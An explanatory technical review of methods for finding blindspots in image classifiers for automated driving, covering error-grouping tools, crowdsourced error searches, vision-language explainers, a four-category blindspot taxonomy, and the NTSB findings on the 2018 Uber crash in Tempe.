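A group with 20 errors in 40 images scores 0.5 × 20 = 10. A group with 8 errors in 10 images scores 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, and one with 40 errors in 400 scores 0.1 × 40 = 4. Fairly large groups with high error rates therefore rank higher.

The third step uses the probability of the correct label, so PlaneSpot can find confident errors that an uncertainty score misses. This probability is 0.05 for Image 3 and 0.06 for Image 4, compared with 0.40 for Image 1 and 0.97 for Image 2. The two wrong answers now stand out most, whereas Image 1 had much higher entropy than either. When Plumb and colleagues tuned the method, raising this coordinate's weight from zero to 0.025 increased the share of known blindspots it found from 57% to 95%.

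Three earlier methods follow the same general plan with different parts.

| Method | Source of the features | Compression | How it forms groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | A separate network trained to withstand small deliberate changes to images | None | Decision tree |
| Spotlight | The classifier under test | None | Bell-shaped clouds |
| Domino | CLIP, the network trained on images and captions | To 128 numbers | Bell-shaped clouds |
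| PlaneSpot | The classifier under test | To 2 numbers | Bell-shaped clouds |

Suppose the test set contains 50 pictures like Image 3, which shows two traffic lights for different lanes. If the classifier outputs red for nearly all of them and their features are similar, PlaneSpot could group them together without any information about lanes. A person would still have to notice that the classifier is giving the colour of the wrong light, and know why it is the wrong one.

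### A test with planted blindspots

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's blindspots, so a test on a real model can't show how many a method missed. Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck to avoid this problem. It generates simple pictures of squares, rectangles, circles and text, and trains a network to detect whether a picture contains a square. To plant a blindspot, the researchers choose a combination of features, such as a striped orange square with text on a speckled background, and mislabel every matching training image. The trained networks were correct about 99% of the time outside the planted blindspots and almost never inside them.

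The researchers made 100 such configurations, each with one to three blindspots, and let every method return up to ten groups of images. A group belongs to a blindspot if at least 80% of the group's images come from that blindspot. A blindspot counts as found if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of the blindspot's images. For example, suppose a blindspot has 100 images. One group of 50 includes 45 of them, and another group of 48 includes 40 others. Both groups belong to the blindspot and together cover 85 of its images, so the method has found it.

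The discovery rate is the share of planted blindspots that a method finds. The false discovery rate is the share of its groups that belong to no planted blindspot.

| Method | Discovery rate, SpotCheck | False discovery rate, SpotCheck | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

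The last column shows results on MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, in which the researchers planted blindspots such as "zebras" and "elephants with people". They lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50% because the task is harder, but the best method still missed about half the blindspots. They could not calculate a false discovery rate there, since a group outside the planted blindspots might be a real blindspot they had not planted. The low false discovery rates on SpotCheck also make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because they exclude every configuration in which a method found nothing.

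All four methods found a smaller share of the blindspots when a model had more of them. When more features defined a blindspot, making it narrower and rarer, all four did worse on photographs, and all except Spotlight did worse on SpotCheck. Blindspots that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture were also harder to find. Two settings for Spotlight had the same average discovery rate but were good at finding blindspots of different widths, so one setting may not be enough for a model with several blindspots. These results are discouraging for driving because a traffic-light classifier probably has many narrow blindspots, some of which depend on where a light hangs.

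When PlaneSpot missed a blindspot, it was often because it had grouped that blindspot's images with those from another. Plumb and colleagues looked at PlaneSpot's map for ten of the worst cases, and in eight of them they could easily see the blindspots as separate patches. A person looking at the map could have corrected the algorithm, which modestly supports keeping people involved in grouping the images as well as interpreting the groups.

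Planted blindspots may also be easier to find than natural ones. The researchers tried planting them by leaving the matching images out of training, but in all 50 configurations the network did about as well on the missing combinations as on the rest. Mislabelling half of the matching images planted all the intended blindspots in 72% of configurations, and mislabelling 30% did so in only 10%. They therefore mislabelled all of the matching images, which makes the network fail far more completely than most real models are likely to.

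### Why a group overstates the error rate

A discovery method selects images partly because the model gets them wrong, so the model's error rate on a group is not its error rate on all images of the concept the group suggests. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that returned only the other 10% would suggest that the model always fails on such pictures.

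The same thing could happen at pedestrian crossings. Suppose the test set has 500 pictures of red lights at crossings and the classifier gets 50 of them wrong, the same 10% error rate as for all red lights. A discovery method might return a group of 50 pictures that includes 45 of those errors. Because every picture in the group shows a crossing and 90% are misclassified, an engineer might spend months collecting pictures of crossings. The real cause could be something narrower, such as wet paint reflecting the lamp.

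Engineers can check whether the classifier does worse on red lights at crossings by labelling a fresh sample of them, chosen without regard to the classifier's answers, and comparing its error rate on that sample with its error rate on red lights in general. This takes more human work, and someone has to describe the concept in words first.

### Whether people read the groups correctly

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested that step with 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. The model named objects in MS-COCO photographs, and its errors were photographs in which it had missed an airplane, a train, a giraffe, skis or broccoli. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 images and described where the model seemed to do badly. Some groups came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, and some were errors chosen at random.

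The researchers then looked for other images that fitted each description. They used CLIP to rank the candidates and checked the matches by hand. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

| Source of the 20 images | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the student's description |
|---|---|---|
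| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 of 20 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 of 20 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 of 20 |

Discovery methods evidently help people, although only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. The two methods ranked in the opposite order in the planted tests, so a method's discovery rate may not reliably show how useful its groups are to a reader. However, CLIP supplied both Domino's features and the candidates for checking the descriptions, which could have affected the comparison.

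Johnson and colleagues found practically no correlation between how many images in a group fitted its description and whether the description was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. One would expect this if the methods pick out the worst examples of an otherwise harmless concept.

Students also disagreed about what they saw. Three of them described each group, and all three gave the same description, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of the groups from the two methods. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different descriptions. The researchers suggest that a team could treat the different descriptions as competing hypotheses to test, which seems sensible if the team does test them.

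The study is small, and it left out 44 of the 180 descriptions because the researchers found fewer than 15 matching images for each. Those were presumably the narrowest concepts, so the results are weak evidence about rare conditions on the road. But it is hard to dismiss the central finding that, even with the best method, more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong and the reader could not tell which from the images alone.

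### Paying people to find confident errors

People can also search for errors without a group to guide them. In the 2011 paper *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid online workers to find web pages that a hate-speech classifier or an adult-content classifier would get wrong.

They explained that random checks are inadequate because the harmful pages a classifier misses are rare. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier labels 95% of both harmful and harmless pages correctly. It would miss about one harmful page in every 20,000 pages. A person checking pages at random would find about 1,000 false alarms for each missed harmful page.

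Workers received a cent for every five addresses they submitted, and up to 50 cents more for each page the classifier got wrong. The bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. At first, workers had to wait up to a few hours for a human judge's verdict, so the researchers began showing them the classifier's answer immediately. Workers then submitted mostly false alarms, which are easy to find, and some entered random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers finally split the work into two tasks, one for false alarms and one for missed pages.

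The study compared the workers' submissions with a standard check, in which reviewers examine equal numbers of pages from each band of the classifier's confidence. For adult content, the classifier had mislabeled 16% of the pages the reviewers examined and more than 25% of those the workers submitted. For hate speech, the figures were 9% and 27%. The classifier had been 100% confident in a quarter of the errors the workers found, whereas the errors the reviewers found were mostly borderline cases.

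The errors the workers found also formed patterns. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model on them, and it learned to tell harmful pages from harmless ones quite well. It did poorly on the errors the reviewers found, and a model trained on those did poorly on the workers' set, so the two searches had apparently covered different weaknesses.

This is the best evidence in the dispute that people can use their own knowledge to find confident errors, but the percentages count only submitted pages. A worker who had seen the classifier's answer could discard any number of failed attempts before submitting one. The pages were also easy to find with a search engine, while a picture of a rare junction may not exist until somebody drives there. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a public challenge that similarly invited people to find unknown unknowns in image classifiers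 applied to the Open Images collection.

Software can also help people decide where to look. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a method that approximates a model's confident predictions with readable rules. An algorithm chooses the most promising rules, and workers are asked for an example that contradicts a rule. On three datasets, this method found unknown unknowns more efficiently than the best earlier method. For the imaginary classifier, a rule might be "if there are stripes on the road, the light is green". Image 4 is a counterexample, and most drivers could think of one immediately.

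### When the person has blindspots too

The methods described so far treat a person's answer as the standard. Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2019) instead assume that both the human and the agent have blindspots. In their driving example, the agent trained in a simulator without ambulances, and the human has practised only on roads without large trucks. The software has to decide at each moment which of them should drive.

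It first trains a simple model to predict the human's actions. A feature that improves these predictions but that the agent learned to ignore, such as a nearby ambulance, counts as missing from the agent's knowledge. The software then labels possible blindspots in two sets of data:

- In the simulator, it assumes that the agent acts perfectly. If the human's predicted action would earn much less reward, it records a human blindspot.
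- In the human's demonstrations, it looks for moments when the two would act differently. If a missing feature is present, it records an agent blindspot. If none is present, it puts the difference down to human error.

Two random forests learn from these labels, one to predict the agent's blindspots and the other to predict the human's. Control goes to the agent or the human, whichever has the lower predicted probability of a blindspot. If the probabilities near an ambulance are 0.7 for the agent and 0.1 for the human, the human drives.

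There is far more simulator data than demonstration data, so raw counts would exaggerate how often the human is the weaker driver. The researchers correct for this by estimating three shares of real situations: $\alpha_a$, where only the agent has a blindspot, $\alpha_h$, where only the human has one, and $\alpha_n$, where neither does. If $h$ is the share of simulator situations with a human blindspot and $d$ the share of demonstration situations with an agent blindspot, then

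$$h=\frac{\alpha_h}{\alpha_h+\alpha_n},\qquad d=\frac{\alpha_a}{\alpha_a+\alpha_n},\qquad \alpha_a+\alpha_h+\alpha_n=1$$

With $h = 0.2$ and $d = 0.5$, for example, the agent's share is 44%, the human's is 11%, and both can act safely in the remaining 44%.

In a catching game and a simulated three-lane motorway, shared control earned nearly as much reward as the best possible hand-off, and more than the human or the machine alone. For this to work, the system had to ignore harmless differences, such as trees that were green in the simulator and red elsewhere. A version that kept every feature treated red trees as a sign of danger and always gave the human control.

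The "human" in these tests was another program, so the results don't show how well a real driver would take over at short notice. The method also assumes that the machine and the human never have the same blindspot, since the three shares must add up to one. But low sun could hide a red light from both the camera and the driver, and handing over control wouldn't help then.

### Vision-language models as finders

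Much recent work uses vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, to interpret groups of failures. If these models can name the groups reliably, people may have less to do. Three systems from 2025 use them this way, and all three handle object detectors as well as simple classifiers.

The most cautious design keeps experts at the end of the process. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool developed with advice from two specialists in driving perception. The tool takes a detector's missed objects and false detections, and describes each one by the features of the object and of an area twice its size around it. The surroundings can explain a mistake. When a car detector reported three barrels as a car, for example, the wider view showed that they were in a motorcycle's sidecar. The tool then groups similar errors. For a car detector, these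 groups included one from an airport and one containing motorcycles.

The tool explains an error by first having LLaVA, a vision-language model, answer set questions about the picture. GPT-3.5, a language model, uses the answers to generate up to ten rounds of further questions before proposing a cause, and the tool summarises the proposed causes for each group. GPT-3.5 receives only LLaVA's text, so a mistake in LLaVA's description can end up in the explanation. Experts can correct the explanations and type in their own hypotheses to test.

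Yan and colleagues' tool also reduces the overstatement of error rates. Before calculating a group's precision and recall, it adds correct detections whose features are close to those of the errors. The resulting figures are fairer than those based on errors alone, but they still describe a region of feature space rather than a concept expressed in words.

*HiBug2* (2025), as described in *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), first uses a vision-language model to attach descriptive tags to each object, then searches for combinations of tags associated with errors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues object that separate tags can't express relations between objects. For instance, the tags "two traffic lights", "red" and "green" would fit Image 3, but they would fit equally well if the red light were the one that applied.

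Zhang and colleagues have a language model propose full sentences about what might cause failures, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". More proposals come from patterns in descriptions of the actual images. A vision-language model then judges whether each proposal fits each object. Its raw scores for "yes" and "no", $z_y$ and $z_n$, become a number between zero and one:

$$c=\frac{e^{z_y}}{e^{z_y}+e^{z_n}}$$

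For example, if "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 0, $c$ is 0.88. The program keeps a proposal only if errors become more common as $c$ rises. This helps catch invented matches, because a description unrelated to the failures should show no such trend.

However, the main version of the check looks fairly weak. It sorts the objects by $c$, calculates the trend within many small windows and keeps the steepest. One or two errors could produce a steep trend by chance in a window where $c$ runs only from 0.90 to 0.95. The researchers also tried a stricter version, which requires a statistically significant rank correlation of at least 0.5.

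The paper's benchmark contains errors on about 12,000 images, including 3,769 from the driving dataset KITTI. On the detection tasks, 73% of the top ten results from the paper's method were correct, compared with 63% for the best alternative. Most of the images show everyday scenes or faces, so this is only limited evidence about driving.

To build the benchmark, three experienced researchers studied the errors and defined 42 kinds of failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. The researchers then replaced all other predictions with the correct answers, so that no unexplained errors remained. The score therefore measures how well software recovers patterns the researchers had already noticed, and software gets no credit for finding a pattern they missed.

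### Whether the finders share the gaps

A vision-language model might lack the same concept as the model under test. There is little direct evidence on this, but an experiment by Plumb and colleagues comes close. When they replaced the CLIP features in Domino with those of the classifier under test, Domino's discovery rate on SpotCheck rose from 64% to 80%. CLIP was trained on photographs from the web, and its features were evidently less suited to SpotCheck's artificial squares and circles. On real photographs, Domino with CLIP found far more blindspots than Spotlight, which uses the classifier's own features.

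The experiment shows that a finder's training limits what it can find, but not that the finder misses the same things as the model under test. Some overlap seems likely in driving. Web captions seldom mention which lane a traffic light applies to, so a model trained on them could easily describe the group around Image 3 as "junctions with two traffic lights". This description is too broad, because it includes junctions where both lights show the same colour and the classifier is right. Testing the description on new images would reveal a lower error rate than expected, but an engineer who knows about lanes would probably have to supply a better one.

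As long as people provide the correct labels, the 50 pictures like Image 3 still count as mistakes, and a person can look at them even if the finder fails to explain them. It would be riskier to save labour by having a vision-language model label the test images too. If that model also mistook the left-turn light for the relevant one, it would label Image 3 red, the classifier's answer would count as correct, and the picture would never enter the search.

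## Whether the four categories are distinct

The four categories may be four kinds of blindspot, or just four ways of looking for them. For example, if PlaneSpot grouped 50 pictures like Image 3 before anyone had looked at them, "human-identified blindspot" would be an odd name for the result, even though the pictures and the classifier would be the same. The difference matters when engineers count blindspots, because they will count some inputs twice if the categories overlap. It also matters when they average the four scores, as Rajendran and colleagues plan to do.

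### Separate signals and separate remedies

The case for distinct categories is that each has its own signal, its own detection method and a remedy that suits it.

| Category | Signal | Detection method | Natural remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Nearly even probabilities | Entropy, disagreement in an ensemble | Label images near the decision boundary |
| Data | Features far from the training set | Distance, counts of named conditions | Record the missing conditions, or don't drive in them |
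| Human-identified | A person sees a concept that the model lacks | Ratings, corrections, groups of errors | Build in the concept, such as the car's lane |
| Safety | An error would put someone at risk | Severity ratings, effect on the planner | Add an independent safeguard |

Some evidence in earlier sections supports the distinction. Shin and Kim's distance score provided information that confidence did not, and in the study by Attenberg and colleagues, paid workers and a standard check found different weaknesses.

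Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) also argue in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that one kind of wrong output can have several causes, each needing a different remedy. For example, a classifier might misread a red light because there is water on the lens or because the signal has a foreign design. New training images would help the classifier recognize the foreign signal, but a wiper would work better for the wet lens.

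However, different causes can share a remedy. Abrecht and colleagues point out that combining sensors can help with several problems, including unstable predictions and deliberately misleading images. In the 2022 paper, the remedy for all four categories is to have a person label the image and then retrain the model.

### Four different kinds of name

The objection to treating the four categories as distinct is that they are based on different criteria, so one blindspot could belong to several. "Model blindspot" describes the state of the model, "data blindspot" describes the training set, "human-identified" refers to who noticed the problem, and "safety" refers to what an error would cause.

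Suppose a picture shows a pedestrian crossing at night, with headlights reflected in the signal, and the classifier gives red and green nearly equal probabilities. The picture belongs to a model blindspot, a data blindspot and a safety blindspot at the same time.

Rajendran and colleagues define human-identified blindspots as conceptual gaps that the first two categories don't cover, so on a strict reading they can't overlap with those two. But this definition makes the category depend on the current scores. For example, retraining the classifier on equal numbers of pictures from both lanes would raise the entropy of Image 3, which would then count as a model blindspot even though the missing concept would be the same.

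The scores are also less independent than their names suggest. For an unlabelled image, all four depend on the classifier's own features, so anything those features omit may be missing from all four scores.

### Averaging the four scores

The 2022 paper doesn't specify how to put the four scores on a common scale before averaging them. In the table, entropy keeps its 0-to-1 scale. Distance is divided by its highest value, 4.2, and criticality by its highest value, 1.2. The five levels of ambiguity count as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

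| Image | Entropy | Distance | Ambiguity | Criticality | Average | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, sun glare | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.69 | Correct |
| 2, night | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.60 | Correct |
| 3, two lights | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.43 | Wrong, false stop |
| 4, pedestrian crossing | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | Wrong, false go |

The average ranks the two correct answers first and the most dangerous error last by a wide margin. Image 1 ranks highest because glare raises three of its scores, so the average counts the glare three times. The glare makes the classifier uncertain, makes the lamp hard for a person to read, and is one of the visible factors the annotator ticks when rating exposure.

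The order also depends on the scaling. If distance and criticality were not divided by their highest values, Image 2 would rank first with 1.45 and Image 1 would score 0.91, because distance has the widest range. Image 4 would still be last.

Replacing exposure with the probability of the wrong colours would give Image 4 the highest criticality, though this requires the correct label. Its average would still be only 0.38, because the one very high score is averaged with three low ones. That is about the same as Image 3's 0.39, and Image 1 would still lead with 0.59. Engineers could instead take the top image from each list, but on the original scores this would also leave out Image 4, which doesn't lead any list.

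These numbers are invented, and the images were chosen to make the categories easy to tell apart. The example shows that an average can rank a dangerous error last, but not how often this would happen with real images.

### The experiment planned in 2022

Rajendran and colleagues planned an experiment that could have provided data. The experiment would have compared six rules for choosing which images to label for a traffic-light classifier: random choice, entropy, distance, ambiguity, criticality and the average of the four scores.

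They proposed four measures of success:

- The F1 score reveals failures on rare classes. If 30 of 1,000 test lights are amber, a classifier that never outputs amber can still be 97% accurate, but its F1 score for amber is zero.
- Uncertainty reduction is the fall in entropy on the test images. A classifier that becomes more confident in wrong answers also improves on this measure, so the paper advises reading it alongside accuracy or F1.
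- Query relevance measures whether the rule selected the right images.
- Safety-weighted accuracy gives more weight to images on which an error could cause an accident.

The paper reports no results and lists a large experiment with several volunteers as a next step. Two searches for later results found none.

The third measure, query relevance, is partly circular. It is the average of the same four scores for the images that people labelled, minus the average for the rest. The table shows this calculation for the four invented images, with each rule choosing two.

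| Selection rule | Images chosen | Query relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four scores | 1 and 2 | 0.37 |
| Distance | 1 and 2 | 0.37 |
| Criticality | 1 and 2 | 0.37 |
| Ambiguity | 1 and 3 | 0.20 |
| Random choice | Any two | 0, on average |
| Entropy | 1 and 4 | −0.10 |
| Perfect error finder | 3 and 4 | −0.37 |

A rule that selects the highest averages must get the best possible result on a measure that compares those averages, regardless of how the images affect the classifier. The other rules get partial credit because each of their scores makes up a quarter of the measure. Here a method that found both errors would come last, below random choice, which should do worst according to the paper. A fairer measure would be how much the classifier improves on a separate test set after training on the selected images.

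The paper calls the images that people don't label "auto-labelled" but doesn't explain how they get their labels. If the classifier labels them and the engineers train on the results, Image 4 would enter the training set labelled as a green light, and retraining would reinforce the error.

The six rules would also be a limited test of whether the categories are distinct, because they cover only each score alone and all four together. Testing whether each score adds anything to the other three would require four more rules, each leaving out one score.

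### The 2018 crash in Tempe

A real accident shows how the categories work in practice. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the automated system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

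| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
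| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The label mattered because the software used it to predict where an object would go. The software usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

The software also used an object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the label changed. If a person moves 0.7 metres sideways in half a second, two positions are enough to calculate a sideways speed of 1.4 metres per second. If the label changes between them, the software has only one usable position and can't detect that the person is moving.

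A correct label alone might not have been enough. Away from a crosswalk, the software didn't assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road, and it could predict a crossing from their observed speed only if it continuously classified them as pedestrians. The NTSB attributes the wrong label to the missing crosswalk in one passage, but its analysis treats the labelling failure and the missing goal as separate limitations.

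At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software registered an emergency. Avoiding a collision would have required braking harder than the system's limit of 7 m/s². In such cases, the design suppressed braking for one second so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator received no warning during that second.

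When the delay ended, the system sounded an alert and began planning a gradual slowdown. It was not designed to brake at full force just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The operator had been looking down for about five seconds and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. The label changes were therefore only part of the explanation.

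### Which categories the crash fits

The crash gives some support to all four categories, but only the safety category clearly applies.

| Category | Evidence that it fits | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The label changed repeatedly | NTSB's timeline lists labels without probabilities, so each label could have been confident |
| Data | A person pushing a bicycle across a road at night is an unusual sight | The test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times |
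| Human-identified | Operators knew that people cross away from crosswalks | The missing crossing goal was part of the software's design, and a trained network's missing concept may not explain it |
| Safety | The wrong labels contributed to a death | The harm also depended on the rest of the system and the operator |

The data category is especially hard to judge. Driving a route 50,000 times doesn't guarantee that the training set contained many people pushing bicycles across it. Some operators told the NTSB that they had occasionally encountered pedestrians crossing mid-block and that their own training as operators had prepared them for it, so people in the company knew about the danger without rating any images.

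Uber's changes after the crash also show how much the safety category depends on the rest of the system. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and no longer delayed emergency braking. The software could then predict that an object labelled "bicycle" that moved steadily sideways would cross the car's lane. The same wrong label would be less dangerous, so an input could leave the safety category without any change to the classifier.

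Uber replayed the sensor data with newer software and reported that the software would have correctly classified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This was the company's own simulation, and it included other changes, so it doesn't show which change mattered most.

Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, might also have helped. In Volvo's simulations, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic. Still, an independent braking system doesn't need a correct label from the failed classifier, a protection that more labelled images wouldn't provide.

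An investigator can therefore use the categories as four questions to ask about one crash. Assigning the crash to a single category would hide most of what went wrong.

### Other ways to divide failures

Abrecht and colleagues sort their 14 safety concerns into four groups by main source: the open world in which the car drives, the preparation of data, the characteristics of neural networks, and analysis and evaluation. A concern creates a weakness in the network, and a triggering condition turns that weakness into a wrong output, which may then cause dangerous behaviour. In their example, a network that hasn't been trained on a new type of stop sign may misread it, but this isn't dangerous if the network mistakes it for another sign that also requires stopping.

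This scheme separates causes from consequences, whereas the 2022 categories mix them. It also includes causes that the 2022 categories don't name, such as wrong labels and nearly identical images in the training and test sets. Its groups still overlap somewhat. New images can be unlike the training set because the car's surroundings have changed over time, which belongs to the open-world group, or because they came from a different camera, which belongs to data preparation. Abrecht and colleagues designed the grouping partly to help different teams work together, and some overlap does little harm for that purpose.

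ISO 21448, the standard for hazards from insufficient performance, classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they can lead to hazardous behaviour. This gives four areas that can't overlap for a given system at a given time. If nobody has noticed the classifier's error in Image 4, the scenario is unknown and hazardous. It becomes known and hazardous when an engineer discovers it, and known and not hazardous when a repair removes the danger.

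The 2022 categories could be arranged better around the two questions. Engineers can use entropy, distance and human judgement to turn unknown scenarios into known ones, and severity to help decide which of them are hazardous. They could then rate severity separately for every blindspot, however they found it. But the standard's scheme doesn't explain why a scenario is hazardous, so it gives less guidance on repairs.

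*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) divides prediction errors into three types. Generalisation error occurs on new data of the same kind as the training data. Distributional error is the increase in error when the new data differ in kind, and adversarial error comes from deliberate manipulation. Suppose a classifier trained on daytime images misreads 2% of new daytime images and 9% of night images. The generalisation error is 2% and the distributional error is the additional 7 percentage points. This split counts no error twice, but it applies only to error rates, because the individual errors on night images cannot be assigned to one type or the other.

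Edge cases, the novel or rare situations that need special attention in a car's design, are also hard to divide into distinct categories. In *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) list safety-critical scenarios, statistical anomalies, drops in performance and environmental extremes, but note that these groups often overlap, since one scenario can be dangerous, rare and extreme at once. They think a detailed classification of edge cases may be unhelpful and instead classify the detection methods, first by the part of the vehicle's software involved and then by technique.

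Their solution would suit the 2022 categories well. An algorithm that calculates entropy clearly differs from one that calculates distance, even if both select the same image.

### How to measure the overlap

Researchers could measure how much the categories overlap by applying all four scores to the same images. A random sample of 100,000 labelled traffic-light images would contain about 200 errors.

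One group would rate ambiguity and another severity, without seeing the classifier's output or each other's ratings. At ten seconds an image, rating every image once would take about 280 hours for each question. Several people should rate at least part of the sample, because an overlap between two scores means little if people disagree about the ratings.

The researchers would then use each score to flag the same share of the images, say the top 1%, or 1,000 images. Because ambiguity has five levels, many images would tie, and the researchers could break the ties at random or by averaging several ratings. Two unrelated scores would have about 10 flagged images in common by chance. An overlap of 400 would be 40 times that number, but 600 of the images flagged by each score would still be missed by the other.

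The researchers should also count the errors that only one score flagged. If distance alone flagged 20 of the 200 errors, its unique contribution would be 10%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. A score that flagged many unusual images but few errors that the other scores missed would be distinct but not very useful. Counting the errors that no score flagged would show how common cases like Image 4 are.

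In a final test, the researchers would retrain the classifier with all four scores and then with each one left out, using the same number of labels every time. They would repeat each version several times, because training results vary, and compare false gos on a separate test set. They could also use simulated driving to check whether the severity ratings matched the actual consequences. If leaving out ambiguity made no difference, for instance, engineers could stop collecting those ratings, even if people found the category easy to recognise.
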